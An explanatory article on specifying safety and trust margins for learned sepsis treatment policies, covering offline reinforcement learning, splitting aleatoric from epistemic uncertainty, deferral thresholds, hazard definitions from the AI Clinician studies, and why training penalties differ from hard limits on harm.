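# Safety and trust margins for learned treatment policies: setting acceptable uncertainty thresholds for medical AI

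## What would a safety margin on a learned policy be?

A learned treatment policy is a rule, trained on patient data, for choosing a treatment based on a patient's condition. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) lists early examples for mechanical ventilation, sepsis and schizophrenia. Some policies only advise a clinician, while others carry out the treatment, as an insulin pump does when it adjusts its own dose. Any such policy will sometimes choose badly, so whoever builds, licenses or uses one has to decide how much harm is tolerable, how strong the proof must be that harm stays below that level, and how uncertain the software's choice may be before a person takes over. Safety and trust margins express those decisions as numbers.

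Much of the research concerns sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give intravenous fluids and, if blood pressure stays too low, add vasopressors, drugs that raise it. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety, puts hospital mortality in septic shock, the severe form, at over 40% and describes the right balance between fluids and vasopressors as still open to debate. In 2018, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, presented the AI Clinician, a system that suggests doses of both. Most later work on the problem builds on it.

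### One patient, one decision every four hours

The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions and their long-term effects. The *state* is a summary of the patient at the moment of decision. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) started from 38 measurements and patient characteristics, including vital signs and laboratory results, and compressed the patient's history so far into a short list of numbers. The *action* is the treatment for one interval. Sun and Tang used five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible combinations. With four-hour intervals, the levels are as follows:

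| Level | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Highest vasopressor dose (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to under 1,000 | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 to under 2,000 | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 or more | 0.45 or more |

The *reward* is a score for how things turn out. Sun and Tang gave 100 points at the end if the patient survived, 0 if not, and no points before then. The *return* is the total reward over the whole course of treatment, with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a number just below 1. They trained with γ = 0.99, so a survivor with twenty decisions on record has a return of 0.99¹⁹ × 100, or about 83, and a patient who dies has a return of 0. A *policy* maps states to actions, and training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return.

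The choices behind these definitions affect what the policy recommends. The four-hour interval is a convention inherited from the AI Clinician, and ten of the thirteen earlier sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list used only that interval. Their own comparison gave mixed results, though intervals of one and two hours did best overall in one of their two training set-ups. The list of actions matters too. When Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy that could only decide whether to intubate, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did, but the excess disappeared once they added fluids and vasopressors to its options. They also contrast sepsis with glucose control in diabetes, where a policy could receive a reward at every step for keeping the patient's glucose in range. In sepsis, the one result that counts may not be known for days, so evidence about a policy's harms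 arrives slowly.

### Learning from records

Reinforcement learning systems ordinarily improve by trial and error. Nobody wants to do that with critically ill patients without some evidence that the new strategy may be better than current practice, so researchers use *offline reinforcement learning*, which trains the policy on recorded treatment decisions and their outcomes. However, the records only show what happened after the treatment each patient received, not what would have happened under the 24 other combinations the doctor could have chosen.

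Gottesman and colleagues used a cohort of 19,275 patients with an average of 13 decisions each, or about 250,000 decisions. In one experiment they grouped patients by condition into 750 states, which with 25 actions makes 18,750 state-action pairs. If the decisions were spread evenly, each pair would have about 13 examples. But doctors tend to treat similar patients in similar ways, so a few pairs have most of the examples and many have hardly any.

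A search for the highest return can lead a policy into those gaps. An estimate based on three patients can easily be too high by luck, and a procedure that always picks the highest estimate will tend to pick such errors. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a pull toward the treatments that the records cannot verify. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which makes little clinical sense. Almost all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records held almost no information on what happens to such patients without aggressive treatment, and the algorithm scored that untried option above the one with known bad results.

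Forbidding rare actions is a partial remedy. The AI Clinician's designers dropped transitions that appeared fewer than five times in the data, and Sun and Tang masked out actions that clinicians were unlikely to take in a given state. Five examples are still weak evidence for a claim about survival. A minimum count also doesn't address confounding, in which some factor influences both the treatment and the outcome. Sicker patients get more treatment and die more often, so treatment can look harmful unless the data capture how sick they were.

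### Two kinds of uncertainty

A policy's recommendation for a patient can be uncertain for two reasons. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from chance in the patient's course. For example, two patients with identical readings may receive the same vasopressor dose, and only one recovers. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the model's limited data or poor fit. It is high when a patient has a new disease, or when doctors have seldom given a drug to patients of that type. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) distinguishes the two by whether they can be reduced. More data would shrink only the epistemic part.

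Epistemic uncertainty can be large even when a policy's output looks definite. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 clusters and trained a policy, then repeated this four times on the same data with a different random start for the clustering each time. The new policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices, yet a clinician using any one of them would have seen a single clear dose.

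The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest, because what counts as aleatoric depends on which measurements the model uses. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a dice roll, the usual example of pure chance, is also a physical process. Similarly, a difference between patients might look random when a model uses only blood pressure and lactate, but predictable when it also uses a heart scan.

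The distinction still has practical value because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (Festor, Luise and colleagues, 2021) estimates them separately for a sepsis policy and explains how clinicians should respond to each. If aleatoric uncertainty is high and epistemic uncertainty is low, there are good grounds for treating the patient's course as unpredictable, and clinicians should watch that patient closely. If epistemic uncertainty is high, the model's recommendation rests on too little information, and clinicians should give it little weight.

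### From a phrase to a definition

Beyond showing these estimates to clinicians, Festor and colleagues eventually wanted developers, regulators and users to be able to "specify safety and trust margins" for such systems. They did not define either term, and the phrase covers at least two separate things.

A *safety margin* is a limit on how often or how badly a policy may cause harm across many patients, together with the confidence required in showing that the limit holds. A *trust margin* applies to one patient at one moment. It is the degree of uncertainty beyond which the software flags a recommendation, withholds it, or passes the case to a clinician. Both depend on *thresholds*, the numbers at which a decision changes, such as from pass to fail or from showing a recommendation to withholding it.

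*Before the Clinic* (2025), a set of design principles for healthcare AI, describes something close to a trust margin, in which the system defers to human judgement when uncertainty passes an acceptable level. Developers can check this behaviour before clinical use by plotting the share of cases the system still answers against its error rate on those cases, and choose the operating point with clinicians. The plot is needed because a strict trust margin can make almost any safety margin easy to meet. For example, a useless policy that hands over every case makes no harmful recommendations.

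### What a complete specification contains

A testable safety margin has five parts: the harm it measures, the limit on that harm, the confidence level, the patients and period it covers, and what happens if the limit is breached. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four hazardous dosing decisions that could serve as the harm. They were defined for a safety assessment of the AI Clinician, and one is leaving a patient with very low blood pressure almost untreated. The specification below is an invented example based on that hazard, and its numbers have no clinical authority.

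> This is an invented specification for a sepsis dosing policy. Of the four-hourly decisions made while a patient's mean arterial pressure is below 55 mm Hg, at most 2% may recommend both no vasopressor and 20 mL of fluid an hour or less. The developer must show this at 95% confidence. For twelve months after launch, the limit covers adults with sepsis during their first 72 hours of treatment in the intensive care units of three named hospitals. If a monthly check no longer shows that the policy meets the limit, the hospitals must switch off the recommendations within a day, and the developer must pass a new test before they are switched back on.

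If the text said only "unsafe recommendations", without the pressure and the doses, a developer and a hospital could count different events under that name. The 2022 paper notes that no clear threshold defines low blood pressure, so the developer could use 55 mm Hg and the hospital 65, the traditional treatment target. The measure also has to fit the policy's actions. Level 1 in the table above runs up to 125 mL an hour, so if software reports only the level, a reader can't tell whether the recommended dose is above or below a cut-off of 20 mL an hour.

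Combining hazards under one limit causes a subtler problem, because it can allow a high error rate on the rarer hazard. Another of the four decisions is to give the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose pressure is above 95 mm Hg. In the data behind the 2022 paper, readings that high were about four times as common as readings below 55. With a single 2% limit on the two hazards together, a policy could leave roughly one in ten of the low-pressure cases untreated and still pass, provided it made no mistakes with the high-pressure cases.

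Without the limit, the text promises that bad recommendations will be uncommon, which no test can contradict.

The harm from leaving out the confidence level is harder to see. Suppose a developer checks 20 low-pressure decisions and finds none hazardous. The observed rate of zero is below the 2% limit, but a policy with a true rate of 10% would produce the same result about one time in eight. Supporting a 2% limit at 95% confidence requires 149 independent decisions with none hazardous, and more in practice because successive decisions about one patient are not independent. The confidence level, written 1 − δ, is how often the checking procedure would be right over repeated samples of data, not the probability that this particular policy is safe.

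If the limit doesn't specify which patients and what period it covers, the developer could meet it using old records from a different hospital, and nobody could say whether it still held a year after launch. The limit should also specify the time between recommendations. If the software moved from four-hour to one-hour steps, the same 2 in 100 would allow up to four times as many hazardous recommendations per patient per day.

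Finally, if breaching the margin has no consequence, the breach is only something to note in a report, and the policy keeps recommending doses as before.

### Advising, acting and writing prescriptions

The invented specification counts recommendations, which suits a policy that advises. A bad recommendation harms a patient only if a clinician follows it. If clinicians caught nine out of ten hazardous recommendations, a 2% rate of them would lead to a 0.2% rate of hazardous treatments, and a policy that acted alone would need a limit ten times stricter to leave patients equally safe. The looser limit for an advising policy therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that clinicians catch the errors. Handing over to a clinician also works differently, because an advising policy can show nothing, while a system that controls a dose needs a safe default until someone arrives.

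For sepsis, the published evidence supports at most the advisory role. The AI Clinician's developers wrote in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the tool was not yet ready for clinical use and needed prospective testing. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, concludes that decision support is appropriate at this stage and that any unsupervised use would require stronger evidence.

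Systems built on large language models are policies in the same sense, because they take in a patient's condition and output a treatment. However, they learn from text and may never see a reward that depends on what happened to a patient. Their actions are also hard to define because, as Pei and colleagues explain, a free-text recommendation is one sample of text, with no explicit probabilities that a statistical test could use. To address this, they trained a language model to imitate clinicians' sepsis doses and allowed it to answer only with one of five vasopressor levels and one of five fluid levels, so that they could calculate the exact probability of all 25 combinations. A separate numerical model then chooses among the likely combinations by estimated long-term outcome.

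The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) already sets terms under which Doctronic may authorise prescription renewals in Utah. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes the company's product as based on a large language model. The agreement is about half complete when measured against the five parts. It specifies the patients (Utah residents with an existing prescription), a fixed list of drugs and a period of twelve months. It also covers failure, since the state can demand a plan to fix a problem and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes out, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it goes out.

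The agreement lacks the numbers that would make this a safety margin. It lists benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no required value or confidence level for any of them. Cases go to a physician when their complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", but the agreement doesn't state those thresholds. The review was large enough to support a numerical limit. If physicians had found no unsafe renewals among the first 250 patients, counting one renewal each, that would have justified an upper limit of about 1.2% on the rate of unsafe renewals among similar patients, at 95% confidence.

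## How can a policy report what it does not know?

A trust margin requires a measure of uncertainty to compare with its threshold, and an ordinary reinforcement learning policy does not provide one. It estimates the expected return of each treatment and recommends the treatment with the highest estimate. But that estimate can be 60 whether it is based on thousands of patients or three, and whether those patients all did moderately well or some did well and others badly. The method that Festor and colleagues applied to sepsis estimates a distribution of possible returns instead of a single value, then measures how much of the spread comes from chance and how much from limited data.

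### From an average to a distribution

*Distributional reinforcement learning* estimates the whole distribution of returns for each state and treatment. The version used here describes that distribution by N *quantiles*, each a value below which a given share of returns should fall. For the i-th quantile, that share is τᵢ = i/(N + 1), so three quantiles have shares of 25%, 50% and 75%.

A neural network learns these values through an uneven penalty. Let z be a sampled return and q the network's current estimate of the quantile at level τ. The penalty is τ(z − q) if the return is above the estimate and (1 − τ)(q − z) if it is below. For the 25% quantile, the penalty is 2.5 when the estimate is 10 points below the return and 7.5 when it is 10 points above. The larger penalty for overestimates pushes the estimate down until a quarter of returns lie below it. For the 50% quantile, the two penalties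 are equal, and the estimate settles at the median.

The network learns partly from its own predictions, without waiting for the patient's final outcome. Its training target for each recorded step is the reward for that step plus the discounted distribution it currently predicts for the next state. In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019) developed the method that Festor and colleagues adapted. They note that it measures only "one-step" epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the training target rather than the patient's eventual return. The estimate for a dose can therefore look well supported even if the prediction for the following state is poor.

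### Splitting the variance

A network's predictions depend on its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. With limited data, many settings of θ fit about equally well. A Bayesian method gives each setting a probability given the data. The resulting distribution is the *posterior*, P(θ | S), where S is the set of sampled returns. The plausible settings predict nearly the same quantiles where data are plentiful, but their predictions diverge where data are scarce.

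Write yᵢ(θ, x, a) for the i-th quantile that a network with parameters θ predicts for state x and treatment a. Festor and colleagues use these two formulas:

> σ²(epistemic) = Eᵢ [ var_θ ( yᵢ(θ, x, a) ) ]
>
> σ²(aleatoric) = varᵢ [ E_θ ( yᵢ(θ, x, a) ) ]

Here E is an average, var is a variance, θ is drawn from the posterior, and every quantile has equal weight. The epistemic formula measures how much the plausible networks' predictions vary for each quantile, then averages the results over the quantiles. The aleatoric formula averages the networks' predictions for each quantile, then measures how much those averages vary across the quantiles. Clements and colleagues proved that the two quantities add up to the total variance.

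Consider two treatments, three quantiles and two draws of θ, and suppose for simplicity that those two draws are the whole posterior.

| | Quantiles in draw 1 | Quantiles in draw 2 | Average over the draws | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 40, 60, 80 | 40, 60, 80 | 40, 60, 80 | about 267 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 50, 50, 50 | 70, 70, 70 | 60, 60, 60 | 0 | 100 |

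For Treatment 1, the averaged quantiles are 20 below the mean, at the mean and 20 above it, so the aleatoric variance is (400 + 0 + 400)/3, or about 267. The draws agree, so the epistemic variance is 0. For Treatment 2, each draw is 10 points from the average at every quantile, so the epistemic variance is 100. The averaged quantiles are all equal, so the aleatoric variance is 0. Both treatments have an expected return of 60, so an ordinary policy would rank them equally. Outcomes vary between patients on Treatment 1, and the draws agree on how much. With Treatment 2, the model predicts the same result for every patient, but the draws differ on whether that result is 50 or 70.

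A real posterior has far more than two settings. Clements and colleagues approximated it with two networks and a formula that corrects for the small sample. This correction would give Treatment 2 an epistemic variance of 200 instead of 100. The corrected formula is right on average over many pairs of networks, but a trust margin has to work for each patient, and the estimate from a single pair can be well off for a particular patient.

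### Tests on grids and on sepsis records

Festor and colleagues first tried the formulas in two grid worlds, small simulated boards on which a software agent moves from square to square towards a goal. The designers of such a board know which squares have random outcomes and which have gaps in the data, so they can check whether the estimates identify the right squares.

One board had 7 × 7 squares and no randomness. The agent's training memory contained only about 1% of its moves from the central square, and epistemic uncertainty was high there. Aleatoric uncertainty was small everywhere. The other board, 2 × 6, had a cliff between start and goal and a wind that pushed the agent over the edge with 20% probability. Aleatoric uncertainty was highest where the wind could change the return most, and it fell as the agent neared the goal. Epistemic uncertainty was higher in the top right squares,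 which the agent had seldom reached because it kept falling.

In an earlier cliff test, Clements and colleagues showed that separating the two kinds of uncertainty can change an agent's behaviour. A path along the ledge had an expected return of 4.8, and a safe path had a certain return of 4. The researchers penalised actions with high aleatoric uncertainty. The version of the agent that estimated this from the spread of a single network's quantiles, which also picks up epistemic uncertainty, took longer to find the safe path and fell more often than the version with the separated estimate. Both versions also used epistemic uncertainty to encourage the agent to try unfamiliar actions. That is useful in a simulation, where a fall harms nobody, but with patients, high epistemic uncertainty should count against a treatment.

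For the sepsis test, Festor and colleagues used a simplified model of intensive care with 752 patient states and 25 treatments, adapted from the AI Clinician's model. Epistemic uncertainty was mostly low in states with many visits and high only in states with few visits.

This is the desired pattern, but the test counted visits to states, not how often doctors had given each treatment in them, so it could miss a rarely tried dose in a common state. The paper is also inconsistent about where the visits came from. Its text refers to the patient data, but the plot's caption refers to simulated runs of the learned policy. If the caption is right, the plot is weak evidence that the estimate tracks the number of real patients.

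Festor and colleagues sketch a screen for clinicians that would show the recommended dose, a confidence score based on epistemic uncertainty, and a measure of how variable the patient's outcome is likely to be, based on aleatoric uncertainty. They suggest that clinicians could then concentrate on the patients with the most uncertainty and leave the rest "under the care" of the AI. This would require a cut-off between confident and uncertain, but they do not choose one.

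The estimates were also not tested for calibration, meaning whether they match what happens to patients. One test would be to check whether predictions are more accurate when the confidence score is high. Without calibration testing, nobody can say whether an epistemic variance of 100 is alarming or routine.

They also describe variance as a proxy for uncertainty. It is a rough proxy because it treats unexpectedly good and unexpectedly bad outcomes the same. Suppose the only reward is 100 points for survival. Ignoring discounting, the aleatoric variance is then 10,000 × p(1 − p), where p is the chance of survival. That is 2,500 for a patient with a 50% chance and 475 for a patient with a 5% chance, so the screen would show the patient who is very likely to die as the more predictable one. This is accurate, but it is no reason to watch that patient less. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic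 Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the measure should follow from the decision and the harm of getting it wrong. Variance is the right choice when the harm grows with the square of the error. That assumption is hard to defend when one error is a needless dose and the other is untreated shock.

### Other ways to estimate epistemic uncertainty

The most familiar alternative is an *ensemble*. Developers train several networks separately and use their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Monte Carlo dropout* instead runs one network many times, with different units switched off at random each time. Other methods need only one run. *Deep kernel learning* adds a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, and *evidential networks* estimate how dense the training data are around a given state.

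*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) compared all four on three simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. It tested whether epistemic uncertainty fell as the agent gained experience, and whether it was high when random noise replaced the agent's readings.

| Method | Did epistemic uncertainty fall during training? | Did it flag random noise? | Does it separate the two uncertainties? |
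|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | No | Poorly | Yes |
| Ensemble | No | Poorly | Yes |
| Deep kernel learning | No | Well | No |
| Evidential network | Yes | Well | Yes |

An ensemble that barely reacts to pure noise offers little protection to a patient with an unfamiliar disease, whose readings will look far more ordinary than noise. However, the agents in this comparison gathered their own data by trial and error, so the ranking may not hold for policies trained on fixed patient records. Theory offers little help in choosing a method because, according to *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025), uncertainty methods for reinforcement learning have succeeded in practice but lack guarantees that their estimates converge.

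The networks in an ensemble can also agree and still be wrong. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which all the networks start out identical. Their disagreement is zero, so the epistemic formula above gives zero however bad the predictions are. The paper's correction adds the squared gap between the ensemble's average prediction and its training target. If every network predicts 60 and the target is 90, the estimate rises from 0 to 900. The target depends on what happened after the treatment, so the correction can help during training but not at the bedside, before the patient receives the dose.

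Neither version detects confounding, because every network trained on the same records can learn the same misleading association. More records will only make the networks agree more closely, without correcting the association.

For sepsis, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined an ensemble with a simple physical model of the circulation. The model treats the arteries like a resistance and a capacitance in an electrical circuit. It helps a neural network use heart rate, blood pressure and other readings to infer quantities missing from the records, such as the volume of blood pumped with each heartbeat. Each hour, the policy chooses among nine treatments instead of the usual 25, so that each treatment has enough examples. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, the researchers drew 25 smaller datasets from the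 records, trained a network on each, and measured how far the predicted distributions lay from a common average. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares whole distributions and not only their variances.

In an example patient who died, uncertainty rose as the patient's condition worsened. Nanayakkara and colleagues attribute this to two factors: such states are rare in the data, and decline has many possible causes. If the pattern is general, the patients left to clinicians under a trust margin on this policy would mostly be the sickest, who would benefit most from good advice.

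Their policy has no such margin. It ranks each treatment by a score:

> score = β × (rescaled expected return) + (1 − β) × (probability that a clinician would choose it) − λ × (epistemic uncertainty)

The user sets β, the weight on the learned policy relative to clinicians' habits, and λ, the penalty for uncertainty. If all nine treatments are equally uncertain, the penalty lowers every score by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change, so the policy still recommends a treatment, however large the uncertainty. A trust margin would need a separate rule based on the size of the uncertainty.

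In *Some Supervision Required*, Tai, Terry and colleagues (2022) used a rule closer to deferral. Their agent copied an existing policy whenever a score based partly on epistemic uncertainty passed a cut-off. The tasks were standard benchmarks, many from robotics, and the rule applied only during training.

### Can the two uncertainties be separated?

Festor and colleagues advise clinicians to respond differently to each kind of uncertainty. This works only if the two estimates measure different things, and several papers since 2024 have cast doubt on whether they do.

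Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, evaluated 19 uncertainty methods on image recognition. Twelve of them gave separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and for each of these the two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 on ImageNet. An image that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. Some correlation was unavoidable, because ambiguous images were also rarer in the training data, but they estimated this unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) also found that two standard methods failed to separate the uncertainties. These findings may not hold for sepsis policies, because Mucsányi and colleagues mainly studied the uncertainty of a predicted label, not the variance of a return. Festor and colleagues described their two estimates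 as distinct but did not report the correlation between them.

This is difficult partly because researchers define epistemic uncertainty in different ways. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, imagine a model that has narrowed a probability down to two candidates, 0 and 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it means the number of plausible models left.

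The same conflict arises for a treatment policy. Suppose one network gives quantiles of 40, 60 and 80, and another gives 60, 60 and 60. Festor and colleagues' formulas split the total variance of 133 equally between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, at about 67 each. Charpentier and colleagues treated the average variance within each network as aleatoric and the variance of the networks' means as epistemic. Both networks have a mean of 60, so this approach counts all 133 as aleatoric, even though the networks disagree about how risky the treatment is. With a threshold of 50 on epistemic variance, the software would withhold the recommendation under Festor and colleagues' definition and show it under Charpentier and colleagues'. A trust margin therefore has to specify how epistemic variance is calculated as well as the threshold.

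An uncertainty threshold may also have to specify the network it applies to. Another paper titled *Position* (2025) cites cases in which epistemic uncertainty collapsed as models grew larger, contrary to expectation. If that happened to a treatment policy, switching to a larger model could bring recommendations under the threshold without any new evidence about patients.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on how people gather new data. In sepsis, a million more records of usual care would reveal little about a treatment that doctors never give, while a trial of that treatment might show whether it works. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* points out that users of decision support often have information that the model does not, so uncertainty that the model cannot reduce may be smaller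 for the clinician.

The main reply to these criticisms is a proof, in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024), that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be separated with the right data. The paper uses the example of a model that reads X-rays and gives a group of scans a 50% chance of needing a cast. Either every scan in the group is ambiguous, or half clearly need a cast, half clearly do not, and the model cannot tell which. With one doctor's label per scan, the two situations look identical. With two independent labels per scan, doctors would disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones. If a model's predictions match the pattern in such repeated labels, its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty will be close to correct on average over the cases that receive the same prediction. For some measures of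 uncertainty, two labels per case are enough.

However, each sepsis patient provides only one outcome label, survival or death. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that health outcomes do not allow repeated labels and say this limit is inherent to the task. Several doctors could each choose a dose for the same patient, but that would measure disagreement about treatment rather than chance in the outcome.

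Other methods for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty have similar limitations. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains the two estimates in separate parts of a model, which greatly reduced their correlation on five benchmarks. But the aleatoric part learns from known ambiguity in the labels, such as disagreement between annotators, and survival records contain no equivalent. *Uncertainty separation via ensemble quantile regression* (2024) proposes gathering more data where uncertainty is high, retraining the models, and counting the uncertainty that disappears as epistemic. Developers with only a fixed set of patient records cannot gather more data.

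A more modest approach is to choose a separate estimator for each job. Mucsányi and colleagues paired a method that detects unfamiliar images with an ordinary measure of prediction uncertainty, and the correlation between the two was only 0.15. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a design in which one estimator checks whether a case is too far from the training data, another checks how uncertain the prediction is, and either can stop the system from answering. A sepsis policy could hand a patient over to a clinician if the records contain too few similar patients who received the recommended dose, or if the predicted returns of the best two treatments are too close to rank reliably. Neither rule requires anyone to decide whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. Each rule would need its own threshold, and conformal prediction can sometimes provide a statistical guarantee for it. Each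 would also need its own test of whether the cases it hands over are the ones the policy gets wrong.

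## How can a limit on harm be built into training?

A trust margin does not protect against harmful doses that a policy recommends with low estimated uncertainty. A safety margin also counts those doses, so developers must account for it while training the policy, before they decide which recommendations to show.

Ordinary training teaches a policy to avoid a dangerous dose only if that dose lowers the average return. To change this, developers can subtract points for hazardous actions, cap the expected amount of harm, train for the worst outcomes instead of the average, or keep the policy close to treatments that doctors have often given. Someone has to choose a number for each method, but only the cap is a limit on harm.

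### From hazards to requirements

Developers first need a list of harms. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) uses a procedure from safety engineering to make one. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers mapped the workflow around a sepsis policy. In this workflow, a doctor proposes a dose, sees the policy's recommendation and then makes the final decision. For each step, the team asked what could happen if its output were missing, unwanted, late or incorrect.

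The team identified six hazards for vasopressors this way. One was a sudden change of dose between two consecutive decisions, which can make blood pressure collapse or surge. The team found 19 possible causes, including a kinked line and a nurse's calculation error. Five lay in the design or training of the model, and the team wrote requirements to address them. The main requirement was that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice".

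Jia and colleagues counted any change in vasopressor dose of more than 0.75 µg per kg per minute as sudden. With their dose levels, that means going from no vasopressor to the highest level in one step, or the reverse. Among 2,160 test patients, 3% had at least one such change under their clinicians, compared with 35% under a policy adapted from earlier research. The researchers then gave the model information about the previous dose and added a training penalty for changes above 0.75, and the share fell to 8%.

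They concluded that the modified policy met the requirement. But 8% is nearly three times the clinicians' rate, and because the requirement contains no number, nobody can say whether that is close enough. The policy would have failed a limit of 4% of patients.

### The AI Clinician's four hazards

A year later, the safety study by Festor and colleagues applied a similar approach to the AI Clinician. Clinical experts defined four hazards, covering too much and too little of each treatment. The researchers then counted how often each hazard occurred among 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. Pressures in the table are in mm Hg. Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which doctors use as a rough guide to whether a patient needs fluid.

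| Hazardous choice | Patient's condition | Decisions in that condition | Hazardous choices by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no vasopressor, and fluid of 20 mL an hour or less | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B: vasopressor above 0.65 µg per kg per minute | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C: no fluid | Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | 661 | 356 (54%) |
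| D: fluid above 240 mL an hour | Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid already accumulated | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

According to the study, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous choices in all, or 2.2% of decision points. The original AI Clinician made 20,079 (2.0%). It did significantly better than clinicians on hazards A, B and D, but not on C. A version retrained to avoid the hazards made 18,929 (1.9%), 12% fewer than the clinicians and 6% fewer than the original.

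The table's four counts for clinicians add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the stated total. Some decisions may fall under two hazards, but such a round difference looks more like an error. If the larger total is right, the retrained policy made 16% fewer hazardous choices than clinicians.

The overall rates also look low because most of the 984,269 decisions involved patients who were not at risk of any of the four hazards. The retrained policy made a hazardous choice in about 12% of the roughly 158,000 decisions covered by the conditions in the table. For hazard A alone, the clinicians' rate was 54%, while the invented specification in the first section allowed 2%.

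Clinicians may have had good reasons for some of these hazardous treatments. Festor and colleagues trained a separate model to find out which patients received them. Patients in hazard A tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, so doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some of the others were probably receiving end-of-life care, although the researchers tried to exclude such patients. Doctors also sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose after a brain haemorrhage, which could count as hazard B. A limit of zero would therefore forbid some good decisions, but a limit copied from clinicians' records might permit many bad ones. The study did not test whether patients did better when their doctors avoided the four hazards.

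### Why a penalty is not a limit

The original AI Clinician received points only at the end, for survival or death. To retrain it, Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points whenever a recorded decision met one of the four definitions. They chose 30 by trial and error, as a penalty large enough to change the policy. The 1.9% rate resulted from this training, and they had not set a target rate.

A penalty lowers the score of a hazardous choice, but the policy will still make that choice if the expected benefit outweighs the penalty. Suppose survival scores 100 and death −100, with no discounting. Each percentage point added to the chance of survival is then worth 2 points. With a penalty of 30, the policy recommends a hazardous dose whenever it estimates that the dose raises the chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points. Such estimates can be badly wrong for rarely used treatments,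 and how often they exceed 15 percentage points depends on the patients. The same penalty could therefore lead the policy to recommend hazardous doses at a rate of 2% in one hospital and 5% in another.

A developer or regulator could set the penalty, but they would have to judge how many hazardous decisions are as bad as one death. That is much harder than choosing a maximum rate of hazardous decisions. Festor and colleagues also used the same 30-point penalty for all four hazards, as if each were equally harmful.

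The retrained policy had a median estimated value of 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for clinicians. The researchers regard this as a small loss of performance, but the two policies' values are not on the same scale because the new reward includes the penalties. Values estimated from old records are also unreliable. The change is clearer in the retrained policy's recommendations, which included low doses of vasopressor more often, probably for patients whose low blood pressure the original would have left untreated.

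### Capping expected harm

Constrained learning makes the limit part of the problem that the algorithm has to solve:

> maximise E[return], subject to E[harm] ≤ d

Here harm could be the number of hazardous decisions in a patient's course of treatment, and the developer chooses the limit, d. Many algorithms still use a penalty to enforce this limit, but they adjust the penalty automatically during training, raising it while expected harm is above d and lowering it when expected harm is below d.

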